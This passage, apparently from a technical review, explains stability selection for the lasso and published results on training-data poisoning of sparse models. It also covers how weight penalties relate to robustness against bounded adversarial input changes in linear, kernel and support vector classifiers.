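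This result limits what the lasso can guarantee for all data, but the lasso can still be stable on some data sets. With uncorrelated variables, for example, the lasso soft-thresholds each least-squares coefficient, so a lasso coefficient never changes by more than the least-squares coefficient does. The result is also weaker evidence in favour of ridge than it may seem. Ridge normally keeps every variable in every sample, so its list of variables is stable but doesn't help identify which ones matter.

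### Stability selection

If the lasso's choice changes from sample to sample, one remedy is to measure how often it changes and keep only the variables that survive. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection does this with any method that selects variables. With the lasso it works as follows:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half for every λ in a chosen range, and record which variables it keeps at each λ.
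3. Repeat with many random halves, and compute for each variable and each λ the share of halves in which the lasso kept it.
4. Keep the variables whose highest share, over all the values of λ, reaches a threshold π.

*Stability Selection* also gives an upper limit on the expected number of false selections, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where q is the average number of variables that the lasso keeps in one half at any λ in the range, and p is the total number of variables. With q = 10, π = 0.9 and p = 1,000, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.125, or one false selection in every eight analyses.

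The formula can be derived from the same numbers. If the lasso keeps 10 of 1,000 variables, an irrelevant variable has a chance of at most about 1% of being among them. If the examples are split into two halves, the chance that the lasso keeps the variable in both is at most 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. A variable kept in 90% of halves can be missing from at least one half in at most 20% of splits, so it must be kept in both halves in at least 80% of them. For a variable kept in both halves on average only once in 10,000 splits, the probability of reaching 80% is at most 0.0001/0.8. Over 1,000 variables, the expected number of irrelevant variables that reach 80% is therefore at most 0.125.

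*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) gives 0.6 to 0.9 as the recommended range for the threshold π. It applies the method to boosting, which builds a model from many small steps. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the threshold has little influence on which variables are selected. However, it strongly affects the guarantee. In the example, lowering π from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the bound from 0.125 to 0.5.

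On the vitamin data, the first four variables that stability selection picked were intact genes. A variant that also adds randomness to the lasso ranked all six intact genes above every shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, given enough data, this variant can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails.

The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which means roughly that each is equally likely to be selected. The second assumption rules out variables like x₃ above, which is irrelevant but far more likely to be selected than pure noise. The bound therefore doesn't cover the cases where the lasso is most likely to select the wrong variables.

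*Variable selection with error control* (2011), by Shah and Samworth, removes both assumptions but changes what counts as an error. Their method draws the halves in pairs with no example in common. Their bound limits the number of selected variables that the lasso would rarely keep in a random half, whether or not those variables are relevant. If the lasso keeps x₃ in nearly every half, selecting x₃ is therefore not an error. The guarantee covers accidents of the sample, which is what selection stability means, but not misleading variables that recur in every sample.

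Near-copies cause the opposite problem. When the penalty leaves room for only one softness gauge, the lasso keeps gauge A in about half of the subsamples and gauge B in the other half. If every λ in the range has this effect, neither gauge reaches a threshold of 0.6, and stability selection discards softness altogether. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) emphasises that the method succeeds only if it ranks the variables well, and splitting the selections between near-copies ranks a useful measurement below weaker ones.

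### Poisoned training data

Random subsampling changes the training data only mildly. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied hostile changes, in which an attacker adds specially made examples to the training data. An adversarial example, by contrast, alters an input to the model without changing the model itself. Developers of security software have reason to worry about poisoning because they often collect their training files from the internet or from users.

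Xiao and colleagues trained the lasso, ridge and elastic net to detect malicious PDF files from the number of times each of 114 keywords occurs in a file. They collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, trained each model on 300 files at a time, tested it on 5,000 others, and averaged the results over five draws. The attacker could add up to 75 files, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set. To build them, the attacker repeatedly adjusted the keyword counts in the direction that most increased the model's loss on the clean data, refitting the model after each change. No count could exceed 20, which kept the counts in the added files plausible.

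With 20% of the data poisoned, the lasso's error rose from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Copying random training files and mislabelling them did far less damage than constructing the poisoned files carefully. An attacker who built the files using a separate sample of 300 did about as well as one with access to the real training data.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the keywords that each method ranked highest before and after the attack. They used an index that corrects for chance:

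index = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here d is the number of keywords, k the length of each list and r the number of keywords the lists share. With d = 114 and k = 30, identical lists score 1, and random lists, which share about eight keywords, score close to 0. Under attack the index fell quickly towards 0, especially for the lasso and the elastic net. For the lasso, poisoning less than 5% of the data (at most 15 files added to 300) was enough to make the choice of keywords almost random.

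Ridge held up better. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads the weight more evenly over more keywords, which limits the influence of any one training file. They also offer the explanation that the lasso keeps few variables, which reduces variance but increases bias. That works well against random noise, but poisoned files push the data systematically in one direction, so they add to the bias, where a sparse method is already weak. The ℓ1 penalty is closely related to protection against an ℓ∞ attacker who alters a linear model's inputs, but that protection does not extend to an attacker who alters its training data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (2020) reports similar results with its own attack on synthetic and real data, and describes the lasso and two variants that select variables in groups as "very vulnerable".

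Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that Xiao's experiments held λ fixed however many files the attacker added. A real developer would tune λ again on the data at hand, and a heavier penalty might blunt the attack. They therefore model the contest as

min over λ, max over poisoned examples: loss on trusted data

where the model's weights always come from minimising the penalised loss on the poisoned training set. The attacker knows everything, including how the developer chooses λ, but cannot touch a small trusted set of clean examples.

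Under these rules, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) found in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* that with an ℓ2 penalty, the chosen λ rose with the share of poisoned examples and dampened the attack. Their 2023 study extends the finding to ℓ1 penalties and deep networks, and reports that regularisation made the selection of variables more stable under poisoning. A fixed λ did worse because it reduced accuracy when there was no attack if it was too high, and left the model easy to poison if it was too low.

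The two sets of results are compatible. A penalty limits how far a few training examples can move the weights, but how strong it must be depends on the attack. Developers with trusted examples can use them to choose that strength. Ordinary cross-validation on the poisoned data would not reveal it, because every held-out part would contain poisoned examples too. A developer with no clean data to tune on is closer to the situation Xiao and colleagues describe.

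### Selecting variables with attacks during training

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, try to select stable variables by perturbing the inputs adversarially during training. They start from LassoNet, a neural network with an added linear part. A lasso-type penalty acts on the linear part, and the rest of the network may use a variable only if that variable's linear weight is not zero. At each training step, they shift every input by a small fixed distance (in the ℓ2 norm) in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then train the network on a weighted mix of its loss on the original and the shifted inputs. They hope that variables with an accidental or spurious link to the label will be less useful for prediction after the shift, so that the penalty removes them.

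They tested this on ColoredMNIST, a set of digit images in which colour correlates with the label during training but not at test time. Both methods discarded about 97% of the inputs. Test accuracy rose from 47.3% with ordinary LassoNet to 51.7% with the attacks, although results varied by several points between runs. The overlap between the variables kept in different runs, measured as the number kept in both runs divided by the number kept in either, rose from 0.456 to 0.519. If each run kept the same number of variables, two runs shared about 63% of them with ordinary LassoNet and 68% with the attacks.

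These runs used the same training samples but different random starting weights, so their overlap is weak evidence of selection stability in the usual sense, which means stability across training samples. On another data set, of protein measurements in mice, the overlap rose from 0.66 to 0.71 with the new method. But the new method also kept more of the variables (37.6% against 34.8%), and longer lists overlap more by chance.

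The medical results are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues used light-scattering measurements to screen 87 people for lung cancer, with 1,264 variables for each person. They claim a 5.3% gain in test accuracy in the abstract, but the gain in the main results is 4.3 points, from 72.1% for LassoNet with 119 variables to 76.4% for the new method with 256. When both methods kept about 120 variables, the new method's accuracy was only 52.9%, against 72.1% for LassoNet. When both kept roughly 250 to 270, the new method reached 76.4% and LassoNet 62.1%. Each test set held only about 17 people, so a single diagnosis changes the accuracy by about six percentage points.

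Huang and colleagues suggest that when the number of variables is tightly limited, the attacks may remove some variables that are predictive but sensitive to small changes. If so, the method then removes real information about the disease rather than chance patterns in the sample.

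## Why a weight penalty protects a linear model against bounded attacks

Ridge and the lasso penalise large weights, which also help an attacker because they turn a small change in an input into a large change in the prediction. For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how large that change can be.

### The worst error within a budget

Suppose a model predicts y as xᵀβ, where x holds the inputs and β the weights. Its residual is r = y − xᵀβ. An attacker adds a change Δ to the inputs, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε in some norm, and the residual becomes

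r − Δᵀβ

To push this as far from zero as possible, the attacker makes |Δᵀβ| as large as the budget allows and gives Δᵀβ the opposite sign to r. With a budget of 1, the largest possible |Δᵀβ| is, by definition, the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖*. With a budget of ε, it is ε‖β‖*. The worst squared error is therefore

(|y − xᵀβ| + ε‖β‖*)²

The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the attacker:

| Limit on the attacker | Best attack | Largest shift in the prediction |
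|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: each variable changes by at most ε | Change every variable by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight | ε‖β‖₁ |
| ℓ2: the change has length at most ε | Move the input parallel to β | ε‖β‖₂ |
| ℓ1: the absolute changes add up to at most ε | Change only the variable with the largest weight | ε · max\|βᵢ\| |

So an ℓ1 penalty limits the damage an ℓ∞ attacker can do, and an ℓ2 penalty does the same for an ℓ2 attacker. The attack in the first row is FGSM. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is −2rβ, so a single FGSM step moves every variable in the most harmful direction. PGD therefore cannot do better against a linear model.

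The identity holds at every input, including inputs that were not in the training data. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show that an attack raises the root-mean-square error on new data by at most ε‖β‖*.

They also give a version for classifiers. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin y·xᵀβ is positive when the classifier is right, and the attacker can lower it by ε‖β‖*. The classifier therefore withstands every attack within the budget if

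y·xᵀβ > ε‖β‖*

Multiplying all of a classifier's weights by ten multiplies both the margins and the dual norm of the weights by ten, so the size of the weights alone does not determine how easy the classifier is to fool. A penalty helps only if it reduces the dual norm by a larger proportion than it reduces the margins. This complication does not arise in regression, because the labels fix the scale of the predictions.

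### Four copies of one measurement

Suppose the mango buyer now has four softness gauges that always agree on untouched fruit, so any four weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions on that fruit. A seller can tamper with the readings within a budget of ε = 0.1.

| Weights on the four gauges | Shift under ℓ∞ attack | Shift under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
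| 3, −2, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the seller can change each of the four readings by 0.1. If one gauge has all the weight, only its reading matters, and the prediction shifts by 0.1. If the weights are equal, each gauge contributes a quarter of 0.1, and the four contributions again add up to 0.1.

Under the ℓ2 limit, the seller has to divide the budget among the gauges. Against the first model, the seller puts the whole change into the first gauge. Against the second, the best attack changes each reading by 0.05, since √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1, and the prediction shifts by only 0.05. With k copies and equal weights, the shift is ε/√k, so spreading the weight over many copies protects strongly against an ℓ2 attacker but not at all against an ℓ∞ attacker.

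Unstable feature selection doesn't necessarily make a model easier to attack. In this example, if the ridge and lasso weights are all positive and have the same total, an ℓ∞ attacker can do equal damage to both models, however unstable the lasso's choice of gauge is.

The model in the last row has large weights that cancel on untouched fruit. The gauges always agree on such fruit, so no test on it can distinguish this model from the others, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift its prediction five times as far. Least squares can produce weights like these when variables are nearly identical and the labels are noisy. The lasso penalty removes them because their ℓ1 norm is 5 instead of 1, and the ridge penalty removes them because their ℓ2 norm is 3.6.

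### Earlier results for the lasso and support vector machines

The link between penalties and worst cases is older than the research on adversarial examples. It comes from robust optimisation, which looks for the solution that does best under the worst disturbance in an allowed set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, applied this to a table X of training data in which each column holds all the measurements of one variable. They allowed a disturbance to change each column by a vector of length at most c, and proved that

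worst ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁

The change to column i can lengthen the residual vector by at most c|βᵢ|. The worst disturbance reaches this limit for every column at once by pointing all the changes along the residual vector, with signs chosen to lengthen it. The right-hand side is the lasso objective with an unsquared error, known as the square-root lasso. It gives the same solutions as the ordinary lasso once the penalty strength is adjusted.

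This gives a second explanation of why the lasso sets weights to zero. Xu and colleagues show that, in essence, a variable keeps a non-zero weight only if it stays relevant under every allowed disturbance. In this sense the lasso selects robust features, although the set it selects is still unstable across samples.

This theorem limits the total change to each column of the data, whereas an attacker who creates adversarial examples has a separate budget for each row. In a table of 100 mangoes, a column budget of 1 allows a change of 0.1 to every softness reading, or a change of 1 to a single reading. If one budget covers the whole table, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, the penalty becomes c‖β‖₂, as *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) notes when it compares the ridge and lasso results.

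Xu and colleagues generalise the theorem so that a penalty in any norm protects against some set of disturbances. The equivalence therefore does not show that a particular penalty's protection is useful, because that depends on whether those disturbances occur in practice.

A similar theorem covers support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that train with the hinge loss. The hinge loss of an example is zero if its margin is at least 1, and below that it rises by one unit for each unit of margin lost. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an attacker who can divide a total budget c among all the training examples. They proved that the worst total loss is

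c‖β‖* + total hinge loss on the undisturbed examples

which is the usual objective of an SVM with a norm penalty. Moving an example by a distance t lowers its margin by at most t‖β‖*, so the total damage cannot exceed c‖β‖*. The attacker reaches that limit by spending the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because its loss rises at the full rate. The theorem assumes that no linear rule separates the two classes, which guarantees that such an example exists. If a linear rule does separate them, the penalised loss is only an upper limit on the worst case.

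The shared budget makes this attacker weak. With 1,000 training examples and c = 10, the penalty protects against an average change of 0.01 per example. If the attacker could move every example by 10, the total budget would be 10,000, and the penalty would have to be up to 1,000 times as strong. Xu and colleagues regard that as overly conservative. This is reasonable for random noise, which rarely pushes every example in its most harmful direction. But adversarial attacks do push each example in that direction, so an ordinary SVM penalty protects against much less than an attack on every input.

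*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, a 2010 survey, treats these equivalences as a concrete link between how well an algorithm learns and how robust it is. The link applies only to robustness against disturbances of the training data under particular budgets.

### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, corresponds to the budget per input. In deep networks it requires a new search for attacks at every step. In linear regression the identity replaces the search with a formula, and training minimises the average of (|r| + ε‖β‖*)² over the examples. Multiplied out, this is

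mean(r²) + 2ε · mean|r| · ‖β‖* + ε²‖β‖*²

The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise large weights. The penalty uses the ℓ1 norm, as in the lasso, if the attack is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, and the ℓ2 norm, as in ridge regression, if the attack is bounded in the ℓ2 norm.

Unlike an ordinary penalty, the middle term grows with the residuals, so it increases automatically when the labels become noisier. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error of ℓ∞ adversarial training in which a suitable ε does not depend on the noise level. The corresponding λ for the lasso is proportional to the noise level, which people rarely know. When they predicted a wheat trait from genetic data, they set ε using simulated noise and got results comparable to those of a lasso with λ tuned by cross-validation.

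They also compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables for each patient (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements) and a score for the later progression of the disease. They plotted how each weight changed as they varied ε or λ. The plots for ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set many weights to exactly zero. Those for ℓ2 adversarial training and ridge were also similar, except under strong regularisation. There the ridge weights declined gradually, but Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) report in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that adversarial training reduced all ten weights to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

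The budget at which this happens has an exact formula. All the weights are zero if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

where the norm in the numerator is the attacker's. Suppose each of the four gauges reads +1 for a soft mango and −1 for a hard one, and the taste score equals the reading. The formula gives a threshold of 1 for an ℓ∞ attacker and 2 for an ℓ2 attacker. These are exactly the budgets at which the attacker can change all four readings to zero and erase the information. Beyond that point the best linear model ignores its inputs, which makes it perfectly robust and useless.

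Ribeiro and colleagues also explain when the match with ridge and the lasso is exact. They consider a model with no constant term, inputs with mean zero, positive labels, and weights small enough that

‖β‖* ≤ |yᵢ| / ‖xᵢ‖ for every example i

No prediction can then exceed its label, so no residual is negative. Because the predictions average zero, the average absolute residual equals the average label, and the middle term becomes a fixed multiple of ‖β‖*. The adversarially trained model is then also a lasso or ridge solution for some λ, although no formula converts ε into λ. In the diabetes data, the plots stay close well beyond the range in which this condition holds. This is explained by a more general result, which requires only that the signs of the residuals be unrelated to the inputs. That is approximately true in large samples if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

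### Small budgets and exact fits

When a model has more variables than training examples, adversarial training with a small budget can fit the training data exactly, noise included. A single example shows why. Let its label be 1 and its input x have length 1. The best weights under an ℓ2 attack are a multiple a of x, and the worst error is

|1 − a| + ε|a|

As a rises from 0 to 1, the first part falls at rate 1 and the second rises at rate ε. The minimum is therefore at a = 1, an exact fit, when ε is below 1, and jumps to a = 0 when ε passes 1. Ridge instead minimises (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so it fits the example exactly only when λ is zero.

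Ribeiro and colleagues prove the general version for n training examples whose rows of inputs are linearly independent. Adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest ‖β‖*, if and only if ε is no larger than

1 / (n · max|αᵢ|)

Here α is the vector that maximises αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. Each αᵢ is the rate at which the smallest norm of an exact fit grows as label i changes. The threshold is therefore low if this rate is high for even one label.

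This result shows that a model can overfit and still be as robust as possible on its training inputs. When the attack budget ε is below the threshold, fitting noisy labels exactly is the best possible defence on those inputs, so training with such a small budget does not stop the model from fitting noise. For labels with normally distributed noise and a large enough sample, Ribeiro and colleagues show that their guarantee of good predictions requires an ε above the threshold.

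With 60 examples and independent, normally distributed inputs, the threshold rose with the number of variables, and the minimum-norm interpolator also became more robust on new inputs. This depends on the norm being minimised being the dual of the one that limits the attack.

### When the penalty and the attacker do not match

Suppose a developer keeps ‖β‖₂ small but the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. The shift in the prediction is then ε‖β‖₁, and for p variables

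‖β‖₁ ≤ √p · ‖β‖₂

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the guarantee weakens by a factor of up to √p, where p is the number of variables. Ribeiro and colleagues derive this bound for the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator and use it to explain why adding variables can make such a model easier to attack. The limit is 2 for the four gauges and 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and the model reaches it when all its weights have the same size. Ridge pushes the weights of similar variables towards equal size, so the sharing that protects against an ℓ2 attacker brings no comparable protection against an ℓ∞ attacker.

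The obvious remedy is to use the dual norm of the expected attack. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, examined when that is the best choice. They studied linear classifiers that train on attacked inputs and also have a weight penalty

λ · Σ|βᵢ|^r

The order r is 1 for the lasso penalty and 2 for ridge. The researchers assumed normally distributed inputs and derived exact error rates for the limit in which the numbers of examples and variables grow in a fixed ratio. Simulations with 1,000 variables agreed with the formulas. The robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one.

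The ℓ1 penalty did better than the ℓ2 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks when data were scarce and the attack budget was large, even with the best λ for each. Its advantage came from a lower boundary error. As the ratio of examples to variables approached zero, the boundary error approached zero with the ℓ1 penalty, but not with penalties of order 2 or 3.

At small budgets the dual norm was no longer the best choice. With as many examples as variables, the best order for the penalty norm moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the ℓ∞ budget grew. A penalty also has to limit the ordinary error that comes from having little data, and ridge does that better when the data are normally distributed. Vilucchio and colleagues give a bound with one term for this ordinary error and one for the attack. The attack term is proportional to the budget ε, so the dual norm matters more as ε grows.

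They also considered attackers who can change the data more easily in some directions than in others. The dual penalty is then largest for weights along the easily changed directions, and it gave the lowest robust error of the penalties they compared. Ridge does not account for which directions are easy to change, and the low-variance directions that it shrinks most may not be among them.

### Extension to kernel methods

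A kernel method fits curved relationships by applying a linear model to transformed inputs. It replaces x with a list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, and a kernel function computes the inner products between such lists without writing them out. The prediction f(x) is linear in φ(x), so the identity carries over. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change φ(x) by a vector of length at most δ and obtain a worst squared error of

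(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in the feature space. Kernel ridge regression penalises the square of the same norm.

Real attackers change x, and only some feature vectors correspond to an input. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the damage from any change to x that moves φ(x) by no more than δ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), an input change of length t moves the features by √(2 − 2exp(−γt²)). With t = 0.1, the features move by 0.14 if γ = 1 and by 1.12 if γ = 100. A narrower kernel (a larger γ) can follow finer detail, but the same input change then uses much more of the allowed δ.

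Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a data set for predicting the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, λ from cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
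| Feature attacks, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attacks, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attacks, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ℓ∞ attacks on the inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The first two models predict untouched data equally well, but under the ℓ∞ attack one does somewhat better than the average and the other does worse. Both methods penalise the same norm, so choosing the right kind of penalty was not enough. Training directly on attacked inputs, shown in the last row, hardly helped, which is surprising. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise, which would make the input version a weak comparison. Finding the worst input change for a nonlinear model is also generally intractable, so the scores under attack may be too high for every method.

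### A penalty for overfitting and a penalty for attack

A model trained on more data needs less regularisation to predict well on clean data. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a training budget proportional to 1/√n for prediction without an attacker, but often a fixed one for robustness. With 100 times as many examples, the first budget falls to a tenth, while a seller who could alter a reading by 0.1 still can. The gap that Donhauser and colleagues found between the best penalties for standard and robust error can therefore widen as the training set grows.

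For linear models, the identity proves a version of the third step of the chain. If "relying on robust features" means having weights with a small dual norm, then such a model limits the damage from an attacker whose change to each input is bounded in the matching norm. The guarantee is weaker if the change is bounded in a different norm, and it does not cover a change in the source of the data. The second step remains unproved, because a model can stop overfitting while the dual norm of its weights is still large enough for an attack to succeed.

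## How overfitting makes a linear classifier easy to fool

Of the models built on the four softness gauges, the easiest to attack had weights of 3 and −2, which cancel on untouched fruit. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain how overfitting can produce weights like these. To fit a few noisy training points, a classifier can tilt its boundary into directions in which the data hardly vary. The boundary then lies close to the data, so a small change can push an input across it. A penalty on the weights can undo this tilt. This case therefore best fits the idea that regularisation reduces overfitting, which leads a model to rely on better cues and makes it harder to fool.

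### Fitting a noisy point by tilting the boundary

Suppose a mango is good exactly when its ripeness is above zero, where ripeness has a standard deviation of 1. The mismatch between colour and softness is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The ideal classifier puts all its weight on ripeness.

Suppose the buyer mistakenly recorded a good mango, with ripeness 0.05 and mismatch −0.02, as bad. A classifier could fit this entry by raising its cut-off for ripeness to just above 0.05, but it would then misclassify about 2% of all mangoes. It could instead give mismatch slightly more than 2.5 times the weight of ripeness, because 0.05 − 2.5 × 0.02 = 0. This turns the weights by about 68° but changes the classification of only 0.8% of mangoes, so it removes the training error while affecting fewer mangoes than raising the cut-off would.

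Tanay and Griffin give a formula for this cost when the inputs are normally distributed. If the weights turn by an angle θ from one direction into another, the share of verdicts that change is

(1/π) · arctan(k · tan θ)

where k is the standard deviation of the data along the new direction divided by that along the old one. In one of their examples k is 0.001, and moving the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of verdicts. If the data do not vary at all along the new direction, no tilt short of 90° changes any verdict.

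An attacker can exploit the tilt, however. A seller who wants to change the verdict without changing the mango's true quality can alter only the mismatch. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out exactly when an attack of this kind exists. Against weights of length 1 and an ℓ2 budget, the seller succeeds if ε · sin θ is at least as large as the classifier's score for that mango, ignoring the sign. With normally distributed inputs, the share of mangoes for which this is possible is

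2Φ(ε · sin θ / s) − 1

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For the mango buyer and a budget of ε = 0.1, the two formulas give:

| Tilt | Wrong verdicts without an attack | Verdicts the seller can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 68° | 0.8% | 20% |
| 85° | 3.6% | 74% |

A single error in the training data makes it possible to flip a fifth of the classifier's predictions, although it still classifies more than 99% of new mangoes correctly.

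The seller's change is a tenth of the usual variation in ripeness but ten times the usual variation in mismatch, so the altered fruit looks unlike anything in the record. However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a 2026 paper reviewing the competing explanations, points out that adversarial examples also exist within the region that natural data occupy. A boundary that runs close to the data in otherwise empty directions cannot explain those examples.

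### How far the data lie from a tilted boundary

A linear classifier's tilt θ is the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the inputs of each class to find its centroid and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer one. The nearest-centroid classifier's weights point straight from one centroid to the other. A simple formula gives the effect of the tilt on distance.

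Let i and j be the centroids of two classes of equal size, with labels −1 and +1. Let w be the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, and b its constant term. The signed distance of an input x from the boundary is w·x + b, and multiplying it by the label makes it positive whenever the classifier is right. The average of this quantity is w·j + b over the second class and −(w·i + b) over the first. The average over all the data is therefore

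½ · w·(j − i) = ½ · ‖j − i‖ · cos θ

Of all linear classifiers, the nearest-centroid classifier has the largest average distance from the data to the decision boundary. If the centroids are 10 apart, that distance is 5. Tilting the boundary reduces it to 2.5 at 60° and 0.44 at 85°, and it approaches zero as the tilt approaches 90°.

Because b cancels, the formula does not depend on where the boundary sits between the centroids. A classifier could put every input in the same class and still have a large average distance, since the correctly classified inputs would be far enough from the boundary to outweigh the rest. The average can also be large when a minority of inputs lie very close to the boundary. It is a useful measure of tilt, but it does not replace robust accuracy.

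### How a weight penalty reduces the tilt

Multiplying all the weights of a classifier by ten leaves its boundary where it was, so it is not obvious why a penalty on their size should turn the boundary. Tanay and Griffin explain this through the loss. A classifier's score for an input is the signed distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖β‖, the length of the weight vector. If d is the distance, counted as positive when the classifier is right, the hinge loss is

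max(0, 1 − ‖β‖ · d)

The length of the weights therefore determines which training points contribute to the loss:

| Distance d | Loss if ‖β‖ = 100 | Loss if ‖β‖ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (a noisy point on the wrong side) | 11 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With large weights, only the noisy point has any loss. Training can reduce that loss by tilting the boundary towards the other points, which have no loss until the boundary comes within 0.01 of them.

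With small weights, correctly classified points contribute to the loss again. As long as no point is more than 10 from the boundary on the correct side, the average loss is exactly 1 minus 0.1 times the average distance. Minimising the loss then maximises the average distance, which leads to the nearest-centroid direction. The noisy point has little influence because it is one of thousands. A penalty limits ‖β‖, which moves training from the large-weight case towards the small-weight case. The logistic loss behaves similarly at both extremes.

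Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, use the same picture to compare these two defences. Weight decay rescales the loss, whereas adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget ε replaces each point's distance d from the boundary with d − ε, as if the point had moved towards the boundary. A moderate shift also makes correctly classified points contribute to the loss again. But if ε exceeds most of the distances, nearly all the data end up on the wrong side of the boundary, and Galloway and colleagues found that this made training unstable. Very strong weight decay only makes the model underfit.

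### Experiments on handwritten digits

Tanay and Griffin tested the account with support vector machines on MNIST. For every pair of digits, they trained 81 classifiers on 3,000 images per class, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 million. Training error was lowest when λ was small, the average distance was largest when λ was large, and test error was lowest in between. The most extreme tilts appeared only with weak penalties, and whether they appeared at all depended on how hard the two digits were to separate. Sevens and nines, for example, are harder to tell apart than zeros and ones.

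In their earlier experiments on threes and sevens, they tracked the direction of the weights more closely. The angle between the weights and the nearest-centroid direction was 4° under the strongest penalty and 83° under the weakest. As the penalty weakened, the weights first turned towards directions in which the images vary a lot, and test error fell. Once training error approached zero, the weights turned towards low-variance directions, and test error rose again. The weights never turned towards directions with no variance, because those can't help separate the training images.

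The first part of this tilt improves predictions because it captures real differences between threes and sevens that the centroids miss, but it also moves the decision boundary closer to the data, which makes the classifier easier to fool. The rest of the tilt increases this vulnerability further and makes the classifier less accurate. Tuning λ on held-out data will remove the harmful tilt but keep the useful part, so reducing overfitting removes only some of the vulnerability, even in this favourable setting.

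Tanay and Griffin used artificial images to isolate the effect of overfitting. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images ignored the left half, and the smallest change that moved an image to the decision boundary turned the right half visibly grey. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could expect an error below 2.5%.

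With suitable regularisation, the classifier tilted by only 3° and its training error was 2.2%. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, tilted by 87°, and became vulnerable to changes that people can barely see. This example also counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, since the classifier is equally linear in all three cases. More pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed looked just as large to the eye.

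Galloway and colleagues re-examined the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to tell threes from sevens and then attacked. The table gives test error with and without an FGSM attack at ε = 0.25.

| Model | Error without attack | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 penalty, starting from the centroid direction | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ2 penalty, from a random start | about 4% | 64% |
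| ℓ1 penalty, from a random start | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM adversarial training | about 4% | 29% |

The improvement from 99% to 59% is partly due to the model's starting weights. Galloway and colleagues started that model from the average three minus the average seven, and these weights alone gave an error of about 60% under attack, with a clean error of 5.2%. The models trained from a random start are better evidence for the penalty, and they show a similar gain. The ℓ1 penalty did better than the ℓ2 penalty, as expected for an ℓ∞ attack, because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞.

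An error of 59% is still worse than tossing a coin. However, the attack is allowed to make large changes to the images, and some of the attacked digits are ambiguous even to people.

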